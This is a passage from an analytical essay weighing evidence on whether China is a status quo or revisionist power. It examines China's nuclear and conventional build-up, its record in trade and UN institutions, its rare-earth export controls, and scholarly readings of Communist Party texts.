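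A state seeking cover would start by building the same survivable force as a frightened one. It would then want the means to fight or threaten a limited nuclear war, such as accurate, low-yield weapons for striking military bases in the region.

| Feature | State that fears for its retaliation | State seeking cover for aggression | Do they differ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warhead numbers | Enough to survive a first strike | At least as many | Only if China far exceeds what survival requires |
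| Launch on warning | Wants it, to save its silo missiles | Wants it for the same reason | No |
| No-first-use policy | Can keep it sincerely | Can keep it until it becomes inconvenient | Barely |
| Theatre weapons | Needs few | Wants many, with low yields | Yes, though not decisively |
| Refusal of arms talks | Wants to hide a small force | Wants to avoid limits | No |

**Warhead numbers.** The highest Pentagon projection of China's arsenal, 1,500 warheads by 2035, is less than half the American stockpile, and the Pentagon has not repeated it since 2022. Some US officials have nonetheless described China as seeking parity with the United States. Kristensen and Korda think China has so far put only one warhead on each missile in its new silo fields, although it has had the technology to carry several since the early 1980s. Missiles with several warheads are better for destroying an enemy's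 silos, so if they are right, China has passed up an easy way to prepare for a first strike. This is evidence against the idea that China is preparing to win a nuclear war, but much weaker evidence against the idea that it wants nuclear weapons to protect it while it fights a conventional one.

Plutonium production could be an early sign of a much larger arsenal. Kristensen and colleagues report that China's existing stocks could support about 1,000 warheads. Two new reactors in Fujian, which Beijing says are civilian, could by some estimates produce more than 330 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium a year, enough for about 80 more warheads at roughly four kilograms each. Diverting that plutonium to weapons would not prove aggressive aims if the United States had meanwhile built a large missile shield.

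**Launch on warning** means firing missiles after detecting an attack but before the incoming warheads land. China probably had five early-warning satellites by early 2025, and its Rocket Force, which operates the land-based missiles, practises the procedure. The United States and Russia have had the same option for decades and describe it as stabilising. Launch on warning raises the risk that a false alarm will start a war, and that risk is the same whether China adopted it out of fear or ambition.

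In a November 2025 white paper, China repeated its pledge never to use nuclear weapons first. China gives up little by making this pledge in peacetime. Chinese officials have said privately that they might respond with nuclear weapons to a conventional attack on their nuclear forces, and the Pentagon thinks Beijing would consider using nuclear weapons first if defeat over Taiwan threatened party rule.

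China's handling of its warheads is somewhat better evidence than the promise. It stores nearly all of them separately from their missiles, and Kristensen and Korda estimate that it had deployed at most 34 in January 2026. This fits a policy of using nuclear weapons only in retaliation. But crews could mount the warheads during a crisis, and Xi may keep them in storage because he does not trust his officers with them.

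**Theatre weapons**, which have the range for a regional war but cannot reach the continental United States, are the evidence that comes closest to distinguishing the two explanations. Kristensen and colleagues estimate, with much uncertainty, that China assigns roughly 100 warheads to regional missiles. The Pentagon says China is probably seeking weapons with yields below 10 kilotons, smaller than the Hiroshima bomb, and that its accurate DF-26 missile would be well suited to delivering them. A country that only wants to deter attacks by threatening cities has little need for such weapons, though it might still want them to answer a limited American strike without destroying a city, since the United States has fielded a low-yield warhead. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that many analysts see China's nuclear programme as regional, aimed partly at deterring Russia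 and India.

Nuclear testing may be further evidence, because substantially new warhead designs would probably require it. In February 2026 a US official accused China of conducting a small nuclear test in June 2020, which Beijing denied. The organisation that monitors the test ban had detected two small seismic events on the day of the alleged test but could not determine their cause. A confirmed test would weaken the reassurance China gave by signing the ban in 1996, though a country might also test because it was worried about its old warheads.

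**Arms talks.** China declined three-way talks with the United States and Russia because, it said, its arsenal was much smaller than theirs. It held consultations with Washington in November 2023, but in its 2025 report the Pentagon again accused China of refusing talks, according to The Washington Times (2025). Small nuclear powers have a good defensive reason to avoid inspections, because an enemy that knows where their missiles are can destroy them. China's willingness to accept limits once its force is secure would be a better test of its aims, but that can't be observed yet.

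A third explanation combines the other two. Tong Zhao, a specialist on China's nuclear policy, argues that Beijing thought its apparent weakness was inviting American assertiveness and wanted to undermine Washington's confidence in its own dominance. Semafor's *China's nuclear thinking has shifted* also reports his observation that many top Chinese officials and experts do not know the government's nuclear strategy. If he is right, even well-placed Chinese sources may be guessing about the motive. A government might want to shake American confidence either to be left alone or to push the United States out of Asia.

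Fear of losing the ability to retaliate explains most of what China has built so far. The main exception is its low-yield weapons, which that fear doesn't explain well. But a state seeking nuclear cover for conventional military action would have built almost the same force by now, so the evidence only slightly favours the first explanation.

### Conventional forces: Taiwan and beyond

China's conventional forces are better evidence of where it expects to fight than of its reasons for fighting. The US Department of Defense judges in *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025) that the Chinese military currently focuses on the First Island Chain, which runs from Japan past Taiwan and the Philippines to the Malay Peninsula.

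Most of the build-up prepares China for a war over Taiwan. *Pole Positioning* (Carr and Köhler, 2025) compares China's forces in 1999 and 2024. Launchers for medium- and intermediate-range missiles rose from 46 to 352. These missiles can reach American bases in Japan and Guam, which China would want to hit if the United States defended Taiwan. Large surface warships rose from 53 to 102. Over the same period, China cut its combat aircraft by 36 per cent, its troops by 18 per cent and its submarines from 71 to 59, as it replaced large, outdated forces with smaller, modern ones.

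China has also built landing barges that can form temporary piers on a beach. The Tribune's *Chinese military threat grows, according to Pentagon report* (2026) explains that the Pentagon's report leaves them out because it covers events only up to the start of 2025. Like the islanders' landing craft, the barges are good evidence that Beijing wants to be able to invade Taiwan, but no evidence of what it would want afterwards. They are weaker evidence that it has decided to invade, since a government that wanted only to deter the island from declaring independence would also need a credible threat.

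Aircraft carriers are more useful for distant operations than near Taiwan, where Chinese aircraft can fly from mainland bases, although a carrier could help to hold off American forces east of the island. Chomsky reports in *U.S. Department of War report outlines Chinese military growth and security risks* that China commissioned its third carrier, the *Fujian*, in November 2025. According to Army Times, the Pentagon expects six more by 2035, which would give China nine to America's 11. Nine carriers would be hard to explain by Taiwan alone, but China still has weak logistics, almost no combat experience and very few bases from which to supply a fleet far from home.

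China might also want a fleet for distant waters to guard its shipping, since it imports most of its oil, much of it through seas that the American navy controls. The carriers would show that China wanted to be a global military power, but not its reasons for wanting to be one.

### The comparison with interwar Japan

Termine and Natalizia compare China from 1989 to 2019 with Japan from 1926 to 1941, which they use as their model of a state that set out to overturn the international order. Japan increased its military spending faster than the United States and Britain did. They write that growth in China's spending stayed far below America's, and take this as a sign of more moderate revisionism.

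Their claim about spending is misleading. China still spends much less than the United States, but its spending grew much faster in percentage terms over those three decades, and again in 2025, when American spending fell by 7.5 per cent. China looks more like Japan than they suggest on their own measure, which is growth compared with the leading powers.

The share of national income spent on the military is a better measure of sacrifice than total spending. Japan spent well over a tenth of its national income on the military after it invaded China in 1937. China's share is far lower, at about 1.7 per cent, and has not risen during its nuclear expansion. Schweller identifies revisionist states by the sacrifices they make, and China has so far sacrificed little by this measure, though its neighbours still have to worry about its total spending.

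The rest of the comparison supports Termine and Natalizia more clearly. Japan began five military confrontations with other states from 1931, made 13 entirely new territorial demands and allied with Germany and Italy. China fought no wars between 1989 and 2019, kept to its old claims and made no new military alliance, though it was the revisionist side in 20 armed disputes short of war. The comparison ends just before China began building its silo fields and fought India in the Galwan valley.

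### The purges

Since 2023 Xi has removed much of the military's senior command. In July of that year he dismissed the two leaders of the Rocket Force and replaced them with officers from the navy and the air force. American intelligence later concluded that corruption had left some missile silos with lids that did not open properly. *Strategic Stability and the Rebuilding of Xi's Military* (Nye and Sun, 2026) traces how far the purge has spread. In May 2026 courts gave two former defence ministers suspended death sentences. In August China's legislature formally removed Zhang Youxia, the senior vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. Only one of the members Xi chose for the commission in 2022 still serves on it with him. Only six of the 27 posts for full generals and admirals in the armed forces and the paramilitary police have a confirmed occupant.

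Nye and Sun expect the damage from the purges to last for years. Officers who owed their promotion to a disgraced general may worry more about the next investigation than about training, and commanders who don't trust one another will struggle to coordinate ships, aircraft and troops. An invasion of Taiwan would require that coordination, so the purges make a deliberate attack less likely in the near future.

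The purges are much weaker evidence about what Xi wants, because a leader who feared a coup would remove generals, and so would one who wanted an honest army that could take Taiwan. Nye and Sun compare the purge with Stalin's in 1937–38, when he repressed more than half of the Soviet Union's senior officers. He still invaded Finland in 1939, and his weakened army suffered hundreds of thousands of casualties.

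## Conduct in international institutions and trade

China's record on international rules differs too much from one area to another, such as between the United Nations Charter and human rights law, to be judged as a whole. American officials of both parties nonetheless accuse China of rejecting the "rules-based international order", as if it were a single set of rules that a country either accepts or rejects. Since 2025 the United States has also broken or abandoned many of the rules it accuses China of threatening.

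### Eight orders instead of one

In *China in a World of Orders*, Johnston (2019) went beyond his 2003 test by dropping the idea of a single liberal order. He argues that scholars should separately judge China's conduct towards each of eight orders: constitutive, military, political development, social development, trade, finance, environment and information. According to the China and the World Program's summary of his view in *CWP's Iain Johnston gives lecture at NUS* (2023), these orders grew out of dealings among many governments, companies and private groups rather than the design of a single power, and their rules often conflict.

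In *The Failures of the 'Failure of Engagement' with China*, Johnston (2019) says that China regularly uses the norms of one international order to oppose those of another. For example, a government that votes against condemning another for jailing dissidents goes against the norms of political development but can appeal to the constitutive norm of non-interference. He thinks China probably gives its strongest support to the constitutive order, moderate support to trade and its weakest support to political development.

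That middle rating reflects a mixed record on trade. China cut its tariffs steeply after it joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2001, and its free trade agreements have become more demanding. Johnston cites an index from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, which shows that China lowered its barriers to trade in services in eight of 22 sectors between 2014 and 2018 and raised them in ten. Most of the increases were small, and the average barrier fell slightly. But China still protected intellectual property poorly, and its regulators were unpredictable.

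Mazarr, Heath and Cevallos (2018) had carried out a similar audit for the think tank RAND, *China and the International Order*. For each part of the order, they asked whether China had an interest in it, broadly supported it, took its rules seriously and had improved its conduct over three or four decades. Their categories largely overlap with Johnston's.

| Order | Main evidence | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
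| Constitutive | Defends sovereignty and a central role for the United Nations | Strongest support, according to Johnston |
| Military | Joined the main arms control treaties; started 33 militarised disputes in 1990–2010, against 43 for the United States | Mostly high support for shared security efforts, according to Mazarr and colleagues |
| Political development | Interned Uyghurs on a mass scale; rejects competitive elections | Weakest support, according to Johnston |
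| Social development | Improved its labour laws but allows no independent unions | Gradual improvement on labour standards, according to Mazarr and colleagues |
| Trade | Lowered tariffs but subsidises industries and presses foreign firms to hand over technology | Moderate support, according to Johnston |
| Finance | Helped during the 2008 crisis and works through the International Monetary Fund | Generally high support, according to Mazarr and colleagues |
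| Environment | Stayed in the Paris climate agreement but kept building coal plants | More committed than in 1997, according to Johnston |
| Information | Wants the United Nations to supervise the internet; censors it at home | Supports state control and opposes the free flow of information |

Mazarr and colleagues found no part of the international order to which China was wholly hostile. China's support was weakest for the American alliance system and for liberal values. Analysts who count alliances as part of the order will therefore find China more revisionist than those who treat them as part of the distribution of power. Chinese leaders say that alliances are not part of the order, and Johnston does not list them separately among his eight orders.

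Splitting up the order in this way prevents the common mistake of treating China's opposition to one set of rules as opposition to all of them. But it doesn't show how much each order matters. Support for the financial rules can't offset opposition to the human rights rules, and the Philippine government can learn little from either about what China will do at sea.

### What compliance can show

Mazarr and colleagues warn that compliance is a poor measure of what rules achieve, because states often sign agreements they already intended to follow. A landlocked country that obeys a whaling ban, for example, gives up nothing. Compliance is informative only when a rule stops a government from doing something it wanted to do.

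By April 2013, WTO members had brought 30 cases against China, of which 18 were over. China had settled nine by agreement and lost nine, and it complied fully with eight of the nine rulings. A government that joined the WTO to wreck it would have had little reason to settle or comply.

China's record of complying with WTO rulings is less impressive than it sounds, because a country that loses a case has to withdraw the offending measure but owes nothing for the damage done during the case, which often lasts two or three years. China could therefore protect an industry until it was strong, lose the case and then comply. Many of the practices that trouble its trading partners also leave too little evidence to win a case. For example, a foreign company may hand over its designs because an official hinted that a permit depended on it, but the company will seldom testify about this while it still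 wants to sell in China.

Mazarr and colleagues call China a "selective revisionist" in economic institutions, one that seeks exceptions for itself. They conclude that taking part in these institutions has changed China's ideas about how to pursue its interests, but not necessarily the interests themselves. If so, China's cooperation depends on the institutions continuing to serve those interests.

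### Comparing China with the United States

Every great power makes exceptions to international rules for itself, so a list of China's exceptions means little without a comparison. Mazarr and colleagues found that China and the United States both rejected the International Criminal Court, the treaty banning landmines and the World Court's authority over questions of sovereignty. China also stayed out of an American-led scheme to intercept weapons shipments and objected to economic sanctions that the Security Council had not approved.

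*Discerning states' revisionist and status-quo orientations* (Chan, Hu and He, 2019) compares China and the United States over time on their policy statements, membership of institutions and treaties, and votes at the United Nations. The results challenge the assumption in much of power-transition theory that a rising state tends to be revisionist while the leading state defends the order.

Treaty ratifications are limited evidence of how a government behaves. China has ratified six of the United Nations' nine core human rights treaties, and the United States has ratified three. China's six include the conventions on the rights of the child and on discrimination against women, neither of which the United States has ratified. Yet hardly anyone would infer from this that people are freer in China. American governments have often refused to ratify treaties that their courts might then enforce,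 whereas the Chinese government can ratify a treaty knowing that no domestic court will use it against the Communist Party.

Ratification and compliance also differ in the law of the sea. China ratified the UN convention but rejected the 2016 arbitration award made under it. The United States never ratified the convention, but its navy treats most of the rules as binding. Counting treaties measures a government's willingness to make formal promises, so it favours governments that can break them with few consequences.

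Chan, Feng and colleagues (2021) expand the argument in *Contesting Revisionism*, a book on why states challenge the norms, rules and institutions of an international order. They distinguish hard revisionism, which relies on force, from soft revisionism, which works through institutions and diplomacy. Both a rising state and the leading one can practise soft revisionism. Schweller's definition missed it because he classed any state that avoided military means as status quo.

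### What votes at the United Nations measure

Votes in the UN General Assembly seem useful for comparing states, because all members vote on the same resolutions. China votes with the majority far more often than the United States does. The US State Department calculated that other members voted with the United States 31 per cent of the time in 2017, down from 41 per cent in 2016.

Three features of the Assembly make these figures hard to interpret. Its resolutions don't bind anyone, so a government usually risks little by its vote. It adopts most of them without a vote, so the data cover the disputed ones. And the same subjects return every year, among them Palestine, nuclear disarmament and the American embargo on Cuba. In October 2024 the Assembly condemned that embargo by 187 votes to two, with the United States and Israel opposed. China voted with the majority, but opposing an American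 embargo is weak evidence of whether a government supports the international order.

The agenda can also change a country's score when its policy has stayed the same. If the Assembly held twice as many votes on Palestine next year, American agreement with the majority would fall even if the United States changed none of its positions. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing votes on resolutions that recur with the same wording each year, but agreement with most governments still doesn't measure support for the rules. Most members are developing countries, many of them governed by autocrats, and a majority can vote to weaken a rule.

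Individual votes on basic principles are more informative than averages. In March 2022, 141 members of the UN General Assembly voted to demand that Russia withdraw from Ukraine. China abstained, although it calls territorial integrity the foundation of world politics. China abstained again on a similar text in February 2025, but this time the United States voted against it, alongside Russia and North Korea. China had declined to defend the status quo on territorial integrity, and the United States had moved further from it than China.

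### American withdrawals and tariffs since 2025

The United States began retreating from international institutions before 2025. In Trump's first two years as president, it left the nuclear agreement with Iran, the UN Human Rights Council and talks on a global migration compact. The Center for American Progress reports that Chinese observers saw these decisions, together with Britain's vote to leave the European Union, as an opening for China in global governance.

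The second Trump administration went much further. On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump ordered the United States out of the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement, and both withdrawals took effect a year later. In January 2026 he ordered withdrawal from 66 more international bodies, including the United Nations climate convention, which the US Senate had approved in 1992.

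China has not replaced the roughly $640 million a year that the United States had been giving the World Health Organization. In May 2025 it promised $500 million over five years, or $100 million a year. The pledge earned China good publicity for less than a sixth of what the United States had been paying. China might have offered more if it were determined to take over global health, or if it valued the organisation for its own sake.

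In trade, the United States and China both broke basic WTO rules in 2025. WTO members promise to keep their tariffs within agreed ceilings and to give every member the same treatment. In April 2025 Trump announced tariffs of at least 10 per cent on most imports, with different rates for different countries, which broke both promises. He then raised the additional tariff on Chinese goods to 145 per cent. China retaliated with 125 per cent without the WTO's permission, which also broke the rules. The two governments cut these rates sharply in May. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court struck down the tariffs that rested on emergency powers, and the administration brought in new ones under another law.

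Washington has also argued openly for changing the rules. In a paper to the WTO in December 2025, it said the principle of equal treatment was unsuited to the present era. Since December 2019 the organisation has had no working appeals court, because successive American administrations have blocked the appointment of judges. A country that loses a case can now, in practice, ignore the ruling by filing an appeal that no judges can hear.

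China's response to the loss of the WTO's appeals court is some of the better evidence that it supports part of the trade order. In 2020 it joined the European Union and others in a substitute system of arbitration, although it could have used the court's absence to escape adverse rulings. In July 2025 the arbitrators ruled against China in a patent case brought by the European Union. In September 2025 China also announced that it would stop seeking the special treatment that developing countries receive in new WTO negotiations. This concession was small, since China kept its developing-country status and all its existing privileges.

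China has strong economic reasons to want open markets abroad. Its trade surplus reached a record $1.2 trillion or so in 2025, and exports make up roughly a fifth of its economy. Zenobia Chan (2026), in *The Defensive Aggressor*, argues that China presents itself as a predictable status quo power partly to divide the United States from its allies. China's speeches in favour of free trade are therefore weak evidence that it is satisfied with the existing order. Its acceptance of trade arbitration that can go against it is somewhat better evidence, though a big exporter would gain more than most countries from preserving that system.

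Many American writers now accept that Washington has caused much of the change. In July 2026, Brookings' *Will China replace America on the world stage?* described America's leading role as eroding, and its guest, the historian Robert Kagan, said of his own country's performance, "We blew it".

### The institutions China has founded

Xi proposed the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB) in 2013, and it opened in Beijing in January 2016 with 57 founding members, including Britain, Germany and Australia. The Obama administration had urged its allies to stay out. It feared that a Chinese-led bank would lend without the World Bank's social and environmental conditions, and so pull borrowers away.

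In the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, China copied the veto that the United States holds at the International Monetary Fund. China has a little over a quarter of the bank's votes, and the most important decisions need three-quarters, so China can block them alone. At the Fund, the threshold is 85 per cent and the United States has about 16.5 per cent of the votes.

Some of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank's decisions would be odd for a tool of Chinese foreign policy. India, China's rival, became the bank's largest borrower. In March 2022, a few weeks after Xi and Vladimir Putin declared a friendship without limits, the bank put its business with Russia and Belarus on hold. Its managers wanted to protect its credit rating, which suggests that access to Western capital markets constrains the bank more than Beijing's friendships do. However, its Canadian head of communications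 resigned in June 2023 and said that Communist Party members dominated the bank. The bank denied this, but Canada suspended its participation.

Mazarr and colleagues think China founded such institutions partly to gain leverage in the old ones. China has about 6 per cent of the votes at the International Monetary Fund, though its share of the world economy is nearly three times as large. Having an alternative bank makes any Chinese threat to take money elsewhere more credible. China has also won some changes from inside. In 2016, for example, the Fund added the renminbi to the basket of currencies that determines the value of its reserve asset.

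The institutions China has created more recently are political. In May 2025, 33 countries signed a convention in Hong Kong founding the International Organization for Mediation, which helps governments settle disputes if all parties agree to take part. It gives China and others a way to handle disputes without a binding judgment, but it takes no cases away from existing courts.

In September 2025 Xi announced the Global Governance Initiative at a summit in Tianjin. It calls for sovereign equality, respect for international law, multilateralism, a focus on people, and practical results. The Toda Peace Institute's *Why China Insists on the Existing International Order* describes it as the newest of four Chinese initiatives and still in need of wider support. The initiative's principles are so general that almost any government could endorse them, so the text is poor evidence of what China would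 change. Its emphasis on sovereign equality excludes an order in which democracies have more standing than other states. But that emphasis is hard to reconcile with China's permanent veto in the Security Council, which Beijing has shown no wish to share. In 2005 China and the United States jointly opposed a plan for more permanent seats, which would probably have gone to Japan and India among others.

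### Redefining human rights

Human rights is the field where China works hardest to change what international rules mean. Under human rights treaties, individuals have rights against their own governments, and other states and the United Nations may criticise a government that violates those rights. China wants governments to put economic development first and to discuss rights through voluntary dialogue, without publicly condemning particular countries.

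In March 2018 China persuaded the Human Rights Council to adopt a resolution on "mutually beneficial cooperation" in human rights by 28 votes to one, with the United States opposed and 17 abstentions. Under this harmless-sounding phrase, cooperation between governments would replace scrutiny of them, and the people they imprison would have no part in it. Other democracies later took the matter more seriously, and a follow-up that China proposed in June 2020 passed by only 23 votes to 16.

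The most important test came in October 2022, after the United Nations human rights office had reported that China's treatment of the Uyghurs in Xinjiang might amount to crimes against humanity. Western governments asked the Human Rights Council only to debate the report, and the Council refused by 19 votes to 17, with 11 abstentions.

Many commentators attribute the result to Chinese loans and pressure. The East-West Center (2023) points out that governments may also have had domestic reasons for their votes. A government that jails its critics has an interest in keeping such reports off the agenda, whether or not it owes China money. If that explanation is right, China led a coalition that already existed, and losing the vote in the Council would not have made the coalition's other members more supportive of human rights.

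China also uses less visible methods. In the committee that sets the United Nations budget, its diplomats have repeatedly proposed cutting human rights posts. Without funding, investigators keep their legal mandate but can't interview witnesses. But the Lowy Institute's *Mixed report card* found that China's efforts at the United Nations in funding, staffing, voting and drafting texts often brought mixed results.

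### Trade coercion and the rare-earth controls

For years, when China punished a country through trade, it usually denied doing so. After South Korea agreed to host an American missile defence system in 2016, Chinese inspectors found fire-safety faults in dozens of shops owned by Lotte, the company that had provided the land. In 2020 Australia called for an inquiry into the origins of Covid-19, and China then imposed tariffs of about 80 per cent on its barley and up to about 200 per cent on its wine, officially because Australia was selling them too cheaply. China lifted these barriers in 2023 and 2024, though Australia had kept the policies Beijing complained of.

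China may have issued these denials because it cares about its reputation for keeping the rules, or because disguised penalties are harder to challenge at the WTO and easier to withdraw without losing face. Either way, it usually aimed to punish policies that affected its security, its territorial claims or the party's reputation, and it showed little interest in rewriting trade law.

China imposed its 2025 rare-earth controls much more openly. It refines about 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, which manufacturers need for the strong magnets in cars, wind turbines and missiles. The United States, the European Union and Japan had challenged China's earlier rare-earth export quotas at the WTO in 2012. China lost the case in 2014 and abolished the quotas at the start of 2015.

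On 4 April 2025, two days after Trump announced his worldwide tariffs, China began to require export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. Officials granted licences slowly, and Ford and Suzuki had to halt some production. On 9 October China announced that it would extend the rules to five more elements, and to foreign-made magnets and other listed materials if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of their value. A German company could have needed Beijing's permission to sell magnets to a South Korean customer.

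The United States had pioneered this kind of control. Since 2020 it had required licences for certain foreign-made chips because their makers used American technology, and ten days before China's October announcement it extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. Beijing could therefore present its own rules as a response. But Chinese officials could hardly have designed such an elaborate system in ten days, so the American measure probably explains the timing of the rules better than the decision to create them.

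Trump threatened a further tariff of 100 per cent. When he met Xi in South Korea on 30 October, China agreed to suspend the October rules for a year, and the United States suspended its new ownership rule and lowered its tariffs. The licences introduced in April stayed in force. In January 2026 China also used export controls against Japan. It banned sales of goods with military uses to the Japanese armed forces after the prime minister, Takaichi Sanae, said a Chinese attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival.

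China would want this leverage whether it was acting from fear or ambition. Chan argues that American export controls reinforced Beijing's long-standing worry about depending on foreign technology, and that Beijing sees its search for self-reliance as largely defensive, even if it looks threatening from outside. A government under a technology embargo would look for something to withhold in return. China's willingness to trade the October rules for American concessions fits this account. The reach of the rules fits it less well, because they would have applied to countries that had imposed no tariffs or chip controls on China.

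The contrast with 2015 is more informative than either motive. That year, China gave up its quotas after losing in court. In 2025 it justified its controls on national security grounds, which the United States has long said judges should not rule on, and there was no appeals court to hear the case. Over that decade China became more powerful and the rules became weaker, so the comparison can't show how much each change contributed to China's tougher conduct.

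### Reform from within or hollowing out

In *China and the logic of illiberal hegemony*, Lim and Ikenberry ask whether China will seek reform inside the existing order or build its own. China could also take a course between the two, keeping the institutions but removing their ability to restrain governments. Mazarr and colleagues thought in 2018 that the greatest risk China posed to the order would come from this sort of quiet influence, which counts of memberships and votes would miss.

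Reforming an international institution and hollowing it out can look the same at first, since both begin with more Chinese staff, money and votes. A reforming government wants more say over decisions that will still bind it, while a government hollowing out an institution wants to prevent decisions from being enforced against itself or anyone it wants to protect.

On that test China looks mostly like a reformer in finance. It wants more votes at the International Monetary Fund, and its own bank follows commercial rules closely enough to have dropped Russia as a customer. In human rights it is stripping the rules of substance, as the votes of 2018 and 2022 show. Trade falls between the two, because China accepts arbitration over patents but uses subsidies and security exemptions to avoid the rules that would most constrain its industrial policy.

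Rolland (2020), in *China's Vision for a New World Order*, interprets the whole pattern as more revisionist. She thinks China seeks a "partial, loose, and malleable hegemony", in which much of the developing world accepts Chinese leadership and Western influence recedes. China would not need to govern other countries or replace every institution. This would explain why Beijing patiently courts majorities at the United Nations. But a large developing country would also seek the support of other developing countries as part of ordinary diplomacy, and many Chinese proposals have won no more than polite approval, which suggests that such a hegemony is still far off.

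The difference between China's conduct in finance and in human rights fits an older pattern in which Beijing mainly resists rules that protect people from their governments. A ruling party worried about its survival would resist those rules whatever its other aims. China's selectiveness is therefore better evidence of the kind of order it would prefer than of how far it wants to spread that order.

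### The status quo when the leading power changes the rules

The labels "status quo" and "revisionist" were easiest to apply when the United States, as the strongest state, defended the rules it had made. "Status quo" could then mean the written rules, the way governments behaved or American leadership, and the choice made little difference. By 2026 the three differed enough for the choice to matter.

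The Paris Agreement shows how the choice of baseline affects whether China counts as revisionist. China has been a member since 2016. The United States joined that year, left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in 2026. If American policy defined the status quo, China would have switched between status quo and revisionist three times on climate without changing its membership. The written agreement is a steadier baseline, and by that standard the United States is the revisionist power on climate.

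A fixed text is also an imperfect benchmark, because rules develop. China appeals to the sovereignty rules in the UN Charter of 1945, while Western governments appeal to the limits that later treaties and practice placed on sovereignty to protect human rights. According to written evidence published by the UK Parliament, these limits never had as much genuine support from non-liberal states as Western governments supposed. *Towards a UN with Chinese characteristics* also treats the Western-centred status quo at the United Nations as one that has kept evolving. A state that wants to restore an earlier version of the rules can call itself conservative, but restoring it would remove protections that people have now.

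Johnston argues for dropping the labels "status quo" and "revisionist" in discussions of institutions. According to the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy's *China's Approaches to International Orders*, he warned in a 2022 lecture that dividing states this way hides American revisionism from Americans, discourages the search for cooperation and feeds the security dilemma. He suggested classifying orders by whether they strengthen or weaken sovereignty.

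That scheme predicts China's positions on human rights and international courts well. It predicts the rare-earth rules badly, since they would have given Beijing a say over trade between other sovereign states. It also leaves out the question of which country leads the institutions. China can defend the WTO's procedures against Washington while wanting Washington to have less influence over them, which makes it a status quo power on the rules but a revisionist one on American leadership.

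## What Communist Party texts say

China's conduct fits more than one account of its aims, so scholars have also studied what its leaders write and say. Rush Doshi, an American political scientist who later worked on China policy in the Biden White House, concludes from party texts that China has been trying since 1989 to displace the United States. David Kang, Jackie Wong and Zenobia Chan conclude from the same kinds of text that China is a status quo power.

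### Which texts carry authority

The party's most authoritative text is the report that its general secretary delivers to the party congress every five years. Officials spend many months drafting it, and party members across the country have to study it. The decisions of the Central Committee, a body of several hundred senior officials, rank next, along with the leader's speeches to closed meetings, such as the conferences that bring Chinese ambassadors home to hear the policy. A leader has reason to be fairly accurate in these speeches because officials will act on them.

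Party media then explain the policy. *Qiushi*, the Central Committee's journal, prints leaders' speeches, sometimes years later. In *People's Daily*, the byline shows how authoritative an article is. According to the China Media Project, "a commentator from this paper" marks the work of top staff who represent views at senior levels of the party. The newspaper signs some foreign policy commentaries "Zhong Sheng", a pun on "voice of China". The Lowy Institute's *Behind Zhong Sheng pseudonym* treats them as an official diplomatic voice.

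White papers and foreign ministry statements are official too, but the government writes them partly for foreign readers. Books by academics and retired officers carry the least authority, though Western writers often quote them because they are blunter.

Chinese leaders use a different tone with foreigners than with party members. In 2019 Vice Foreign Minister Le Yucheng told an academic forum that China had never wanted to challenge or replace the United States (Free Malaysia Today, *No interest to replace US as world power, says China*, 2019). In January 2013 Xi told new members of the Central Committee that China must prepare for a future in which it would hold the dominant position over capitalism. *Qiushi* did not print that passage until 2019. A textbook for Chinese military officers quotes Xi as calling the contest with Western countries "irreconcilable".

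Leaders have motives for what they tell their own side too, so internal texts are not necessarily more honest than public ones. Xi gave the 2013 speech weeks after taking over the party, to officials whose faith in communism he thought was weakening. He warned them about the fall of the Soviet Union, and the promise of eventual victory was good for their morale. Scholars also see only the internal speeches that the party has chosen to publish or that someone has leaked.

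### Doshi's long game

Doshi made the best-known case for a revisionist reading in *The Long Game* (2021). He built a searchable archive of Chinese-language party documents, including leaders' collected works, memoirs and speeches to ambassadors, and gave the most authoritative ones more weight. He searched these texts for a shared idea of strategy, then checked whether China had institutions able to carry it out and whether its conduct matched. If military, economic and diplomatic policy all changed soon after the texts did, he took this as evidence of a single strategy, because a change in only one field could have a cause specific to that field.

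Doshi thinks a leading state controls others through force, benefits and legitimacy. A rising state can "blunt" that control by making it harder to use, or "build" control of its own. He argues that China moved from blunting to building, then expanded its efforts from its own region to the world, each time after its leaders revised their view of American power.

| Strategy | Period | What changed Beijing's view | Key phrase | Conduct Doshi cites |
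|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunting American power | 1989–2008 | The Tiananmen protests, the Gulf War and the Soviet collapse | "Hide capabilities and bide time" | Mines, missiles and submarines; joining Asian forums to limit what Washington could do with them |
| Building regional order | 2008–2016 | The financial crisis | "Actively accomplish something" | Aircraft carriers, the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, the Belt and Road Initiative |
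| Global expansion | From about 2017 | Brexit and Trump's election, then the pandemic | "Great changes unseen in a century" | Overseas bases, a bid to lead in new technologies, a larger role in global governance |

He relies most on passages from speeches to ambassadors. In 1998 Jiang Zemin told them that China had to keep a low profile because of the contrast between its own conditions and those abroad. In 2009 Hu Jintao kept the old formula but added the word "actively" to its call to accomplish something. In December 2017 Xi told the ambassadors that the world was going through great changes unseen in a century.

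Six Chinese scholars discussed the meaning of that last phrase in a panel translated in the Center for Strategic Translation's *How to Recognize and Understand Great Changes of a Century*. All six linked it to the years after the First World War, when the old empires collapsed and the United States and the Soviet Union rose. Most of them named Trump's election and Brexit as symptoms of Western decline.

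These speeches strengthen the case that China was waiting. Jiang tied the low profile to China's circumstances when instructing his diplomats, which implies that the policy could change when the circumstances did. It is less clear what China would then do with its freedom, because fear could also explain the low profile.

The three-stage sequence is Doshi's own interpretation, since "blunting" and "building" are his terms and no published party document sets out the stages as a plan. Scobell and He regard any account of China's grand strategy as a scholar's interpretation. They point out that Xi has never given a speech on grand strategy, and that the Chinese strategist Wang Jisi argued a decade ago that China had none. But a government can follow a strategy without announcing it, so this objection is weak. The timing is a bigger problem for Doshi's account, because China's coercion in the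 South China Sea began to rise in 2007, before the financial crisis that he says started the building stage.

### Counting words

Kang, Wong and Chan published *What Does China Want?* in *International Security* in 2025. According to the extract in Pekingnology, they studied about 12,000 articles and hundreds of speeches by Xi, drawing on *People's Daily*, *Qiushi* and the speeches of senior officials, and used computer-assisted analysis to examine three phrases.

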